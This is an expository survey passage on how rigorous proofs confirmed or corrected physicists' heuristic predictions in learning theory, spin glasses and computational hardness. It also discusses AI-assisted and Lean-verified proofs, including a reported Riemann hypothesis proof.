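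Simulations with d = 50 and 1,250 examples showed the same pattern for random features with the ReLU activation. Wen and colleagues compared a target that depends on one direction with a random polynomial target. They trained with either squared loss or hinge loss, a standard choice for classification, and measured either squared error or the fraction of predictions with the wrong sign. Gaussian equivalence predicted the errors for the random polynomial in all four combinations. For the one-direction target, it was right only when they trained with squared loss and measured squared error.

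The repair keeps the non-Gaussian part of the features. In the degree-two example, this means calculating (g² − 1)/√2 exactly for the direction that matters and making all the other components Gaussian. Wen and colleagues call this a conditional Gaussian equivalent and proved that it gives the correct training and test errors for random features at this scale, for a large class of losses and targets. The new model has only a few non-Gaussian components, so existing Gaussian tools still work on it.

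The earlier theorems covered random features with about d examples and, at larger scales, ridge regression, whose loss is quadratic. These restrictions turn out to be quite a good guide to where the result is safe to use, because outside them it can be false. The multilayer theory that Barbier, Camilli and colleagues published in 2025 also uses about d² examples and assumes jointly Gaussian outputs. This counterexample does not apply to it directly, because the teachers in that theory add up the outputs of many hidden units.

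### Treating a matrix and its transpose as independent

The next assumption usually gives the right answer, but researchers had to find out when. Signal-propagation theory studies how signals and gradients grow or shrink as they pass through the layers of a randomly initialized network. Gradients pass backward through the transposes of the weight matrices used in the forward pass. To simplify the calculation, researchers assumed that each transpose is independent of the original matrix. This is false, since the two contain the same numbers, but the results agreed with simulations.

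The assumption matters for the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar the network's gradients are for two inputs. With a suitable scaling of the weights, a very wide network trained by gradient descent behaves like a linear model that this kernel determines. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) gives a small network for which the assumption leads to the wrong answer. Its first hidden layer outputs n ones. The second layer multiplies them by a random n × n matrix W, whose entries have variance 1/n, and squares each result. The network's output is the average of these squares.

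The gradient with respect to the first layer, scaled by n, is 2WᵀW times the vector of ones. Each entry of this gradient contains 2 times the sum of the squares of one column of W. That sum is close to 1, so the entry has mean 2. Its variance is 4, so its mean square is 8. If Wᵀ were independent of W, each entry would be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and its mean square would be 4, half the correct value.

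The problem disappears if the output is a randomly weighted sum instead of an average, because each of those squares is then multiplied by a random output weight with mean zero, and their contributions cancel. Yang turned this into an easily checked condition, which requires the output weights to have mean zero, be independent of all the other weights, and appear nowhere else in the network. Most standard networks satisfy it at initialization. Hidden layers can still reuse the same matrix many times, as recurrent networks do, although such reuse makes the independence assumption look even less plausible.

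Yang proved that under this condition the usual calculation gives the correct kernel for any architecture built from matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions that grow no faster than a polynomial. Simulations of several architectures with widths from 64 to 8,192 agreed with the formulas. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) gave an earlier justification, but because the gradient of batch normalization can become infinite, it did not cover that case. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) later gave another proof that the condition is sufficient.

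This is good evidence that proofs add understanding. Simulations of standard networks had shown that the assumption worked but not why, so researchers could not tell from them that it fails for a network that ends in a plain average. Still, Yang's counterexample is an artificial network, and Yang does not name any published result that is wrong because of the assumption.

### Four communities

The last case is a boundary that researchers disagreed about. The stochastic block model generates a random network of n nodes in q hidden groups of equal expected size. It links two nodes with probability a/n if they belong to the same group and b/n if they don't. The task is to recover the groups better than by guessing when one sees only the links. The average number of links per node is d = (a + (q − 1)b)/q, and the strength of the group structure is

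λ = (a − b)/(a + (q − 1)b).

Efficient algorithms can detect the groups when dλ² is greater than 1, a threshold called the Kesten–Stigum bound. The bound is tight if no method can detect the groups below it, even with unlimited computing time. In 2011 Aurelien Decelle, Krzakala, Cristopher Moore and Zdeborová used the cavity method to predict when the bound is tight. If links run mainly within groups, they expected it to be tight for up to four groups and not tight for five or more. The case of four groups with links mainly between them remained unclear. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon conjectured that in that case detection below the bound is possible at every average degree.

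Ricci-Tersenghi, Semerjian and Zdeborová (2018), in *Typology of phase transitions in Bayesian inference problems*, reached a different conclusion. They studied whether a tiny amount of information about the groups grows or dies out under the cavity equations. Exactly at the bound, the first-order effect is neutral. With four groups the second-order effect vanishes too, so a third-order coefficient decides the matter. When links run mainly between groups, it is

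w = −7/3 + 5/(d − 1) + 12/(√d + 1).

If w is positive, detection is possible somewhat below the bound, and if w is negative, the bound is tight. The value of w is about 1.1 at d = 10 and about −0.3 at d = 30. w is zero when 7d − 36√d + 14 = 0, which gives d ≈ 22.27. At that degree and exactly at the bound, a node has on average about 2.0 links to its own group and 6.7 to each of the other three.

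Simulation could not have found this boundary. Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues predict that the gap between the Kesten–Stigum bound and the true threshold shrinks as the cube of the distance to the critical degree, so halving that distance makes the gap eight times smaller. They solved the cavity equations numerically at lower degrees and said the results were compatible with their prediction but did not independently confirm it. An earlier physics paper missed the change at high degree.

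Better evidence came from a related problem in which the network has two groups of unequal size. The same kind of expansion predicts that the bound stops being tight once the smaller group has less than about 21% of the nodes. Independent rigorous work on regular trees gave the same value.

Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*, then proved much of the prediction for four groups. If the average degree is above some constant, detection below the bound is impossible, which rules out Abbe and Sandon's conjecture. For low degrees, they proved a result about random trees, which describe the surroundings of a typical node. If the average degree is less than 22.2694, the same number the physicists gave, one can infer something about the root's group from the groups of very distant nodes, even below the bound.

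The two results leave a gap between them. The constant in the high-degree theorem has no stated value, and Mossel and colleagues list as open the claim that the bound is tight at every degree above 22.27. Some readers had treated the whole prediction as settled much earlier. In *The Non-Tightness of the Reconstruction Threshold of a 4 States Symmetric Model*, Liu and Ning (2019) proved a result for a related model and wrote that Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues had "showed" when the bound is tight, although those physicists had called their own computations non-rigorous.

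In this case the heuristic calculation was more reliable than a conjecture by two leading experts on rigorous results. The proof settled which of the two incompatible claims was correct, which numerical work could not do.

### What exposed each problem

The table lists the five cases and the two earlier errors, in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model and the binary perceptron. Its third column gives the check that first produced clear public evidence of each problem.

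| Case | Assumption or claim that failed | What exposed it | State of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at low temperature | All copies are alike | Simple bound (entropy cannot be negative), with simulation | Proved |
| Binary perceptron, capacity of 4/π | Capacity is where solutions shrink to a point | Simple bound | Proved |
| Large committee machines | All copies are alike | Simple bound | Heuristic, with some rigorous bounds |
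| Extensive-rank matrix factorization | Entries of the product are jointly Gaussian | Exact special case | Incomplete |
| Gaussian equivalence with about d² examples | Features and target are jointly Gaussian | Simulation | Proved for a large class of random-feature problems |
| Gradient independence | A matrix and its transpose are independent | Exact special case | Sufficient condition proved |
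| Four communities, links mainly between groups | The same answer holds at every average degree | Better heuristic calculation | Partly proved |

Simple bounds exposed three of the problems in the table, exact special cases exposed two, and simulation and a better heuristic calculation exposed one each. Long proofs were not the first to expose any of them. This supports the physicists' claim that their own checks catch most serious errors. It also suggests that anyone with a new formula should look for a counting bound and a solvable special case before working for years on a theorem.

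The categories are less separate than they look in the tally. Mitchison and Durbin's bound is a theorem, and Yang presented the counterexample together with the proof that explains it. Proofs also mattered more for the corrections than for the discoveries. The replacement formulas are least settled in the two cases without a proved correction, committee machines and matrix factorization.

Seven cases chosen because something went wrong cannot give an error rate, since they leave out all the formulas that were right and all the errors that nobody has found. Checking a result against a bound reveals an error only if the result is impossible, and the bound for committee machines missed an error of about 30% when there were three hidden units. Checking a special case reveals only errors that occur in that case, and simulation can miss small ones. Like the list of confirmed formulas, the tally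 therefore has a selection effect. It is least informative about new calculations, whose risk of error people especially want to know.

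## Predictions about which learning problems are hard to compute

The predictions so far concern what a data set allows in principle, such as how many examples a network can fit or the lowest error any method could reach. Physicists also predict what a fast algorithm can achieve, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The two limits often differ, which leaves a hard phase where the data contain the answer but no known fast algorithm finds it.

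The binary teacher–student perceptron has a hard phase. Above its threshold of about 1.245 examples per weight, trying all 2^N candidates would find the teacher's weights. But *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) reports that the best heuristic algorithms fail between about 1 and 1.5 examples per weight. The stochastic block model with five or more groups also has a hard phase, just below the Kesten–Stigum bound, as Decelle and colleagues predicted.

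### Why physicists expect hardness

One argument for hardness starts from the failure of message passing, which *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (Ghandali, 2026) explains for the block model. Belief propagation, which is message passing for sparse networks, starts with almost no information about the groups, and each round multiplies a small random perturbation by |λ|√d. Below the Kesten–Stigum bound this factor is less than 1, so the perturbation dies out. With five groups, the correct labeling can still be a stable solution of the same equations, but an algorithm would have to start near it, which requires knowing the answer. Physicists compare this to supercooled water, which stays liquid below freezing until a large enough crystal forms.

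The other argument starts from the shape of the solution set. A local search changes a few weights at a time. If solutions are isolated, or form clusters that lie far apart, the search has to cross regions where the weights get many examples wrong, and it tends to get stuck there.

Neither argument is a proof. Proving that no fast algorithm solves one of these problems would prove that P differs from NP, the central conjecture of complexity theory. Theorists therefore prove that particular classes of algorithms fail. One such class is low-degree polynomial algorithms, whose outputs are polynomials of limited degree in the data. It includes many spectral methods, which use eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data, and versions of message passing. Samuel Hopkins conjectured that on many natural problems, polynomials of degree about log n do as well as any fast algorithm.

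The block model prediction has held up well by this standard. Mathematicians proved that fast algorithms work above the Kesten–Stigum bound and that exhaustive search works somewhat below it when there are five or more groups. Chin, Mossel, Sohn and Wein proved that low-degree polynomials fail in that range.

### Isolated solutions in the binary perceptron

Krauth and Mézard's 1989 analysis of the binary perceptron suggested that its typical solutions lie far apart. *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (2014) attributed the problem's difficulty to this separation.

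A teacher's weights are isolated because changing even one weight shifts every weighted sum slightly, and among many examples some sums are close enough to zero to change sign. With 10,000 weights and 5,000 examples, a given single change leaves every answer correct with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁴. Changing more weights makes more answers wrong, but there are also more ways to do it. At half an example per weight, the expected number of other solutions is tiny until about 0.2% of the weights differ.

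With random labels, this calculation doesn't describe typical solutions, because exceptional data sets dominate the averages. In *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (October 2026), Gong and Li avoid this problem by letting the number of examples follow a Poisson distribution, which makes the numbers of examples that rule out different sets of weight vectors independent. Because of this independence, and because each example can only remove solutions, they can bound the share of solutions with a close neighbor without knowing how the total number of solutions fluctuates. They prove that at every ratio of examples to weights, and for every margin, almost all solutions have no other solution within a distance of some fixed fraction of N. Earlier proofs covered only the symmetric version.

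Physicists were right that typical solutions are isolated, but this isolation does not make the problem hard. Kim and Roche had already proved in 1998 that a fast algorithm works below 0.005 examples per weight, where typical solutions are also isolated. According to Baldassi and colleagues, later heuristic algorithms work up to between 0.69 and 0.75 examples per weight, in time roughly proportional to the network's size.

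Baldassi and colleagues proposed that these algorithms find rare solutions in dense regions, which the standard calculation misses because isolated solutions vastly outnumber them. They repeated the replica calculation but weighted each solution by the number of other solutions at a chosen distance, raised to a power y, so that a large y favors dense regions. If y is too large, the entropy of the favored solutions becomes negative, so they used the value of y at which the entropy reaches zero.

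The calculation predicted dense regions at every ratio below capacity. Up to about 0.77 they seemed to belong to one huge connected structure, and Baldassi and colleagues speculated that it breaks up beyond that point. Simulations supported the prediction of dense regions. A random walk through neighboring solutions, starting from one found by an algorithm, could travel a distance of order N. In the teacher–student version, solutions found by algorithms also made fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions, as the calculation predicted. A new algorithm designed to search for dense regions worked up to at least 0.65 examples per weight, while the time needed by simulated annealing, a standard search method, grew exponentially.

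Abbe, Li and Sly later proved in *Binary perceptron* (2021) that, when the ratio of examples to weights is small, both versions of the perceptron have a cluster of solutions connected by changes to a single weight at a time. Some pairs of solutions in the cluster differ in every weight in the symmetric version, and in almost every weight in the ordinary version. A fast algorithm finds solutions in this cluster. It first sets most weights arbitrarily, then sets small blocks of the remaining weights by majority vote to correct the examples that fit worst. In the symmetric version, the cluster must contain a vanishing share of all solutions, because mathematicians had already proved that typical solutions are isolated.

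That left open whether algorithms could also find isolated solutions. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change slightly. Kim and Roche's algorithm is stable in this sense. Suppose a stable algorithm almost always found an isolated solution. After a slight change in the data, a small region around its original output would then almost always contain exactly one solution. If the region were divided in two, a solution in one half would make a solution in the other less likely. But this cannot happen, because nearby weight vectors tend to satisfy the same constraints. The argument limits a stable algorithm's chance of finding an isolated solution to about 84%. It also shows that a stable algorithm that almost always finds some solution almost never finds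 an isolated one.

The proofs still cover much less than the simulations. For the ordinary perceptron at zero margin, the best algorithm with a proof, by Li, Schramm and Zhou, works up to 0.1 examples per weight. Physicists' methods had gaps too. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) notes that calculations with one step of replica symmetry breaking had failed to find the clusters.

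### Tensor principal component analysis

The failure of approximate message passing is an unreliable sign that tensor principal component analysis is hard. The task is to find a hidden unit vector x in d dimensions. In the fourth-order version, each sample is an array of d⁴ numbers, each the product xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ plus independent noise of variance 1. Averaging m samples reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√m.

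Message passing updates a guess by multiplying the averaged array by three copies of the guess. If the guess has overlap R with x, the result has a component of size R³ along x and noise of length about √(d/m). A random guess has an overlap of about 1/√d, so its overlap after one update is about √m/d². This is an improvement only if m is greater than about d³.

A spectral method needs far fewer samples. It rearranges the array into a d² × d² matrix, in which the signal has an eigenvalue of 1 and the largest eigenvalue of the noise is on the order of d/√m. The signal therefore stands out once m is greater than about d².

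| Method | Samples needed, ignoring constants and logarithms | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 100 |
| Best known fast algorithms | d² | 10,000 |
| Approximate message passing from a random start | d³ | 1,000,000 |

For arrays of order p, the three thresholds are d, d^(p/2) and d^(p−1). The error also occurs outside physics. Maleki and colleagues point out that bounds for statistical-query algorithms, which use only noisy averages over the data, also give d³ for symmetric fourth-order arrays.

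In *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA* (2019), Alexander Wein, Ahmed El Alaoui and Cristopher Moore repaired the physics approach by using Ryoichi Kikuchi's older approximation from statistical physics. This approximation tracks groups of variables jointly, whereas ordinary message passing keeps a separate estimate for each coordinate of x. Their algorithm builds a matrix whose rows and columns stand for sets of ℓ coordinates. When two sets differ in exactly four coordinates, the entry for that pair is the data value for those four. The matrix's leading eigenvector estimates products of ℓ coordinates.

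Small groups are enough to reduce the number of samples needed to d², up to logarithmic factors. Increasing the group size ℓ reduces this number further, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ, but the running time grows as d raised to a power proportional to ℓ. This trade-off matches the best known one for sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful general family based on convex optimization.

Maleki and colleagues report that most researchers still expect approximate message passing to be the best fast method for finding a hidden vector in a noisy matrix, as opposed to a higher-order array. The supporting proofs rule out only polynomials of constant degree, which is weaker evidence than ruling out polynomials of degree log n.

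### Exact data and lattice reduction

Some predictions of hardness fail when the data contain no noise. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), by Ilias Zadik, Min Jae Song, Alexander Wein and Joan Bruna, studies points in d dimensions that look Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, u, along which each point's coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. The mean, variance and third moment along u match those of a Gaussian, so methods based on low-degree averages have to detect the fourth moment, which takes about d² points. Lower bounds for low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares algorithms had suggested that the problem was hard with far fewer points.

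Zadik and colleagues solved it with d + 1 points. Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation

c₁z₁ + … + c_(d+1) z_(d+1) = 0,

and one can calculate the coefficients from the data. Taking the component along u gives the same relation between the unknown signs:

c₁s₁ + … + c_(d+1) s_(d+1) = 0.

Many choices of signs make the sum small, but with exact data essentially only the correct choice and its negative make it zero. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, a fast method from 1982 for finding short vectors in a lattice, can find these signs if the coefficients have enough digits. By a rough count, about 1,500 decimal digits are needed for d = 100, so even very small measurement noise makes the method fail.

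The same idea works for phase retrieval, where one observes only the absolute values of random weighted sums of d unknowns. Approximate message passing needs about 1.13 measurements per unknown. Song, Zadik and Bruna showed that lattice reduction needs only d + 1 measurements in total, so the hard phase that physicists had inferred from message passing does not exist for exact data.

### The overlap gap property

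*Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) describes clustering as only a hypothetical explanation of hardness and contrasts it with the overlap gap property, which gives a provable barrier. A problem has this property if any two near-optimal solutions are either closer than a distance ν₁ or farther apart than a larger distance ν₂. Clustering describes typical solutions, but the gap must hold for every pair. The wide cluster that Abbe and colleagues found in the binary perceptron therefore rules out such a gap at low ratios, even though typical solutions are isolated.

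The barrier applies to stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Suppose we run such an algorithm on a data set, then gradually replace the data with an independent set, rerunning it after each small change. The output starts at distance zero from the first answer and, if solutions to unrelated data sets are far apart, ends at a large distance. Because it moves in small steps, it must at some point be at a distance inside the gap, which is impossible if every output is near-optimal. This argument needs a slightly stronger gap, which also covers pairs of solutions to related data sets.

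*Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (2025) lists algorithms that such arguments cover, including approximate message passing, low-depth Boolean circuits, gradient descent and Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. The arguments were first applied to finding large sets of unconnected nodes in a random graph, where fast algorithms find sets about half as large as the largest. The original result compared pairs of solutions and showed that local algorithms can't find sets larger than about 85% of the optimum, which refuted a conjecture that they could reach it. Considering many solutions at once lowers this limit to one half.

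The symmetric binary perceptron gets harder as κ, its limit on the size of the weighted sums, shrinks. With 0.1 examples per weight, solutions exist down to κ ≈ 0.0012, but the best known fast algorithms need κ of order √0.1, or about 0.3. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) proved that a gap involving several solutions blocks stable algorithms, and conjectured where the limit for fast algorithms lies. In 2025 Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan gave a conditional proof of that conjecture. Their theorem covers all fast algorithms but, as *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) notes, it assumes that approximating the shortest vector in a lattice is hard in the worst case. Lattice reduction succeeds on exact data, but this does not contradict the assumption, because that method needs only a very crude approximation.

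An overlap gap does not always mean that a problem is hard. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, proved that finding the shortest path between two nodes of a random graph has an overlap gap, although standard algorithms solve it quickly. Near-shortest paths either coincide or share very few edges, because two partly overlapping paths would create a short cycle, which is rare. Even a polynomial of degree slightly below log n finds the path with high probability. Here the overlap gap rules out only algorithms with an extremely small chance of failure.

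Within two months, Brice Huang and Mark Sellke strengthened the barrier for many other problems, including the search for large unconnected sets. They ruled out low-degree algorithms that succeed even with constant probability, provided the gap is very likely to be present. In the shortest-path problem, the gap is not likely enough for their result to apply. The only earlier exception was a system of random equations with values 0 and 1, which has a gap but can be solved by Gaussian elimination.

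### Montanari's algorithm

For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the physical argument predicted that a fast algorithm should exist, because physicists expected the overlaps between low-energy configurations to cover a range of values without a gap. The model's energy landscape nonetheless has many local minima, and finding the lowest energy, even approximately, is extremely hard in the worst case. A simple spectral method reaches an energy of −0.637 per spin, about 83% of the way to the optimum of −0.763.

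Montanari (2018), in *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, turned this into an algorithm. The algorithm, a form of approximate message passing, takes many small steps, each nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones, then rounds the result to a configuration of spins. The solution of Parisi's formula determines how far each coordinate moves. For any ε > 0, the algorithm gets within a fraction ε of the optimum in time proportional to N², with a constant that depends on ε.

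Montanari's proof assumed that at low temperature the overlap distribution has no gap between zero and its largest value. Numerical solutions of Parisi's formula supported this assumption, but Talagrand's theorem gives only the value of the free energy and does not establish the shape of the distribution, so Montanari's result was conditional on the assumption.

Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved that there is no gap at any temperature below the spin-glass transition. If there were a gap from a to b, a certain function Γ would satisfy Γ(a) = a and Γ(b) = b, so its average slope across the gap would be 1. But its slope at each end could be at most 1, and Lopatto showed that inside a gap the slope can only fall and then rise, so the average would have to be less than 1, a contradiction. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*,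 confirms that Lopatto's result verifies Montanari's assumption, and adds the corresponding result at zero temperature.

Models in which even-sized groups of four or more spins interact have an overlap gap, and message passing should stop short of the optimum. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2026) notes that David Gamarnik and Aukosh Jagannath's argument for this limit on approximate message passing relies on the gap extending from spin configurations to the interior of the cube, which has not been proved.

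### How much rigor changed the predictions

Rigor changed these predictions, although it left the limit formulas in the earlier table unchanged. The isolation of typical solutions and the failure of message passing both turned out to be unreliable signs of hardness. Much of the correction came from fast algorithms with guarantees, since one such algorithm is enough to refute a claim that a problem is hard. Trying to prove barriers also changed the criterion for hardness from the arrangement of typical solutions to a condition on all near-optimal ones, and required researchers to specify which algorithms their hardness claims covered.

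Heuristic work still contributed a lot. The explanation of why algorithms succeed in the binary perceptron came from a replica calculation, and Montanari's algorithm came from physicists' picture of the overlap distribution. People have also drawn wrong conclusions from rigorous barriers by applying them to algorithms the proofs don't cover, such as lattice reduction.

A proved limit formula establishes what happens in its model, but a proved barrier covers only certain algorithms, so another fast algorithm might still work. A prediction of hardness is most credible when the data are noisy, the problem has no exact algebraic structure, and barriers for several classes of algorithm match the point where the best known methods fail. The block model with five or more groups nearly meets these conditions. Exact phase retrieval does not, and the prediction that it would be hard was wrong.

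## What proofs cost, and what changes when AI writes them

Someone can accept that proofs add understanding and still think they take too much work. Parisi proposed his spin-glass formula in 1979, and *Spin glasses and the Parisi formula* (2025) notes that Guerra and Talagrand proved it only in 2003, "after many years of effort". The gap between prediction and first proof was about 12 years for Kabashima's formula, 15 for Gardner's, 26 for Schwarze's committee-machine solution and 27 for the jump in the binary teacher–student perceptron. Proving the storage capacity of the binary perceptron took 37 years, until Shmalo checked the last conditions by computer in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026).

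The median of these six waits is 25 years. The typical wait is probably longer, because the list leaves out formulas that nobody has proved yet. But a long wait doesn't necessarily mean that a proof took a lot of work, since few people may have been trying for much of that time.

The length of a proof is also a poor measure of the work behind it. Guerra's bound takes up 12 journal pages and Talagrand's matching bound 43, but finding the ideas took a long time, and other results had to come first. According to *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026), until 2002 nobody had proved that the free energy per spin even has a limit. The first proof of Parisi's formula covered only models in which spins interact in groups of even size. Dmitry Panchenko and Wei-Kuo Chen later removed that restriction, but they needed a new representation of the free energy and Panchenko's proof of ultrametricity.

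Critics of rigor also worry that it narrows which questions get studied. A theorist who needs a theorem has good reason to choose Gaussian inputs, a single layer and a convex loss, because the mathematical tools work there. Most of the learning formulas that mathematicians have confirmed are for such simple models. But the need for proof only partly explains this. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues published a multilayer theory in 2025 without waiting for proofs, and it still assumes Gaussian inputs and a teacher with the same architecture as the student.

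### Jaffe, Quinn and Thurston

Mathematicians argued about the demands of proof in the 1990s, when ideas from physics were entering geometry and topology. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, compared speculative mathematics to theoretical physics. Physicists can do without proof because experiments test their theories, but mathematics has no experiments of that kind and has to rely on proof. Jaffe and Quinn therefore wanted physicists to regard mathematicians as "intellectual experimentalists". They accepted speculation but wanted it labeled, for instance by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem", and wanted much of the credit reserved for whoever later supplied the proof. Later writers can drop such a label, as one paper did when it treated the four-community prediction as settled.

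One of the replies in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* objected that Jaffe and Quinn's rules would in effect burden one of the few good links between fields. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that they had not been addressing physicists doing physics, for whom a looser style might be entirely appropriate. Their rules were for mathematicians, and for physicists who want their work to count as mathematics, so most replica calculations don't break them.

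In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer Thurston rejected the idea of ranking work on a single scale from speculation to rigor. He thought the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding, with proof as one means to that end, and he measured success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". He had learned this from experience. In the 1970s he rapidly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, and wrote them up in a style that few outsiders could follow. Other mathematicians then left the subject, although many good questions remained. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into helping others understand the ideas. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that the essay was partly self-defense, because Jaffe and Quinn had criticized that later work, whose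 proof Thurston never fully published.

### Certifying and explaining

A proof can show that a formula is correct, and it can also explain the formula by giving people reasons they can follow and use elsewhere. Guerra's interpolation does both, since it proves a bound and shows that the error comes from fluctuations of the overlap. Shmalo's interval computations prove that two functions are never positive but give little idea why. The cavity method often explains a formula without proving it.

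People who say that proofs mostly confirm what physicists knew are talking about certifying that a formula is correct. If the formula has already passed many simulations, proving it takes a lot of work and adds a little confidence. But the tools that transferred to other problems, such as the Gaussian min-max theorem, came from proofs that people could read and adapt.

With AI, people can get a proof without understanding it. Previously, a person had to understand a long argument fairly well to write it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes more generally that solving problems, developing techniques and training people used to advance together, so mathematicians could treat progress in one as a sign of progress in the others.

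### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and no paper explained it.

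The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- Experts had vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
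- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted it after a five-hour run.

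*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said, partly as a joke, that a written version of the proof would exceed 250,000 pages. He then admitted that it would be about 60,000 pages and that most of them were probably unnecessary.

Explanation has come much more slowly. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

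De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such a text is not a proof, because a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight. Tao would call a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. These are partly disputes about the word "proof", and however they are settled, the hypothesis now has a certificate but no explanation.

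### AI in spin-glass and learning theory

In the fields closest to the physics of learning, AI has mostly worked alongside researchers, sometimes in a small role. GPT reviewed the manuscript and checked arguments for *Parisi Formula for the ground state energy of quantum p-Spin Hamiltonians* (2026). ChatGPT explored possible strategies for *The sharp SAT/UNSAT phase transition in random ellipsoid fitting* (2026), a paper on how many random points an ellipsoid can pass through.

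AI contributed more to *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2026), which concerns whether the replica-symmetric formula is right wherever its stability condition holds. That question had been open since 1978. Language models suggested arguments, helped draft the paper and wrote simulations to check the results.

*A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model* (2026) then gave a result for finite systems, with its main theorems checked in Lean. Strictly inside the stable region, the average squared distance between the overlap and its predicted value q is at most C/N, with C independent of N. The paper also shows that the formula's error in the free energy per spin is of order 1/N. For this model, the theorem narrows both the finite-size gap and the derivation gap.

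*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026), which studies a simple model of how a network stores facts, contains both a replica prediction and its rigorous proof. Earlier formulas were typically proved only decades later. The researchers did the replica calculation without AI. Claude then generated a first version of the proof, which the researchers checked and made more readable.

AI proofs written in ordinary mathematical language still need checking. While working on *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, researchers found gaps and errors in GPT-5's output and repaired them over several rounds. They found the model useful for turning computer-assisted arguments into ordinary analysis, which replaces many numerical approximations with a few key estimates and makes a proof easier to read. During work on *Simulated annealing and Weak Poincaré inequalities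 with inverse-polynomial accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Pro produced a false proof that the method could be extended to another problem. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, fixed the proof.

Lean rejects proofs with such gaps, so translating human work into Lean can reveal them there too. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, translated a large part of statistical learning theory into Lean. They planned the proofs, and AI agents wrote the detailed steps. The translation revealed unstated assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks. This supports the claim that rigor exposes hidden assumptions, even in material that mathematicians already considered proved.

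OpenAI's release of October 2026 also includes results in this area. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists results on random satisfiability thresholds and on the memory that Gaussian regression needs. Another entry gives exact thresholds for reconstruction on trees with three and four states, the kind of problem behind the four-community prediction. The catalogue repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

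### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions. It does not guarantee that the theorem means what people think it means.

One risk is that a theorem can pass formal checks while relying on a false assumption. *Guerra Interpolation and Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a Lean proof of every numbered result, in a library of 7,891 lines. A check of 125 of the library's main theorems shows that they depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. However, one result assumes the identity at the center of Guerra's interpolation. The axiom check can't reveal this because the identity is a hypothesis in the theorem's statement, and a theorem with a false hypothesis would also pass. The paper states this assumption openly, and mathematicians have proved the identity elsewhere.

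Another risk is that a formal definition can differ from the one physicists use. Mathlib defines the logarithm of 0 as 0 so that users don't have to handle an undefined value. In the storage problem, the fraction Z of weight vectors that fit every example is almost always 0 above the capacity, so physicists take the average of log Z to be minus infinity. A formal version that overlooked this difference would make (1/N) E[log Z] tend to 0, which is the value for data that rule out no weight vectors. Lean could certify a theorem about this limit, and a reader who didn't know the convention would conclude the opposite of what is true.

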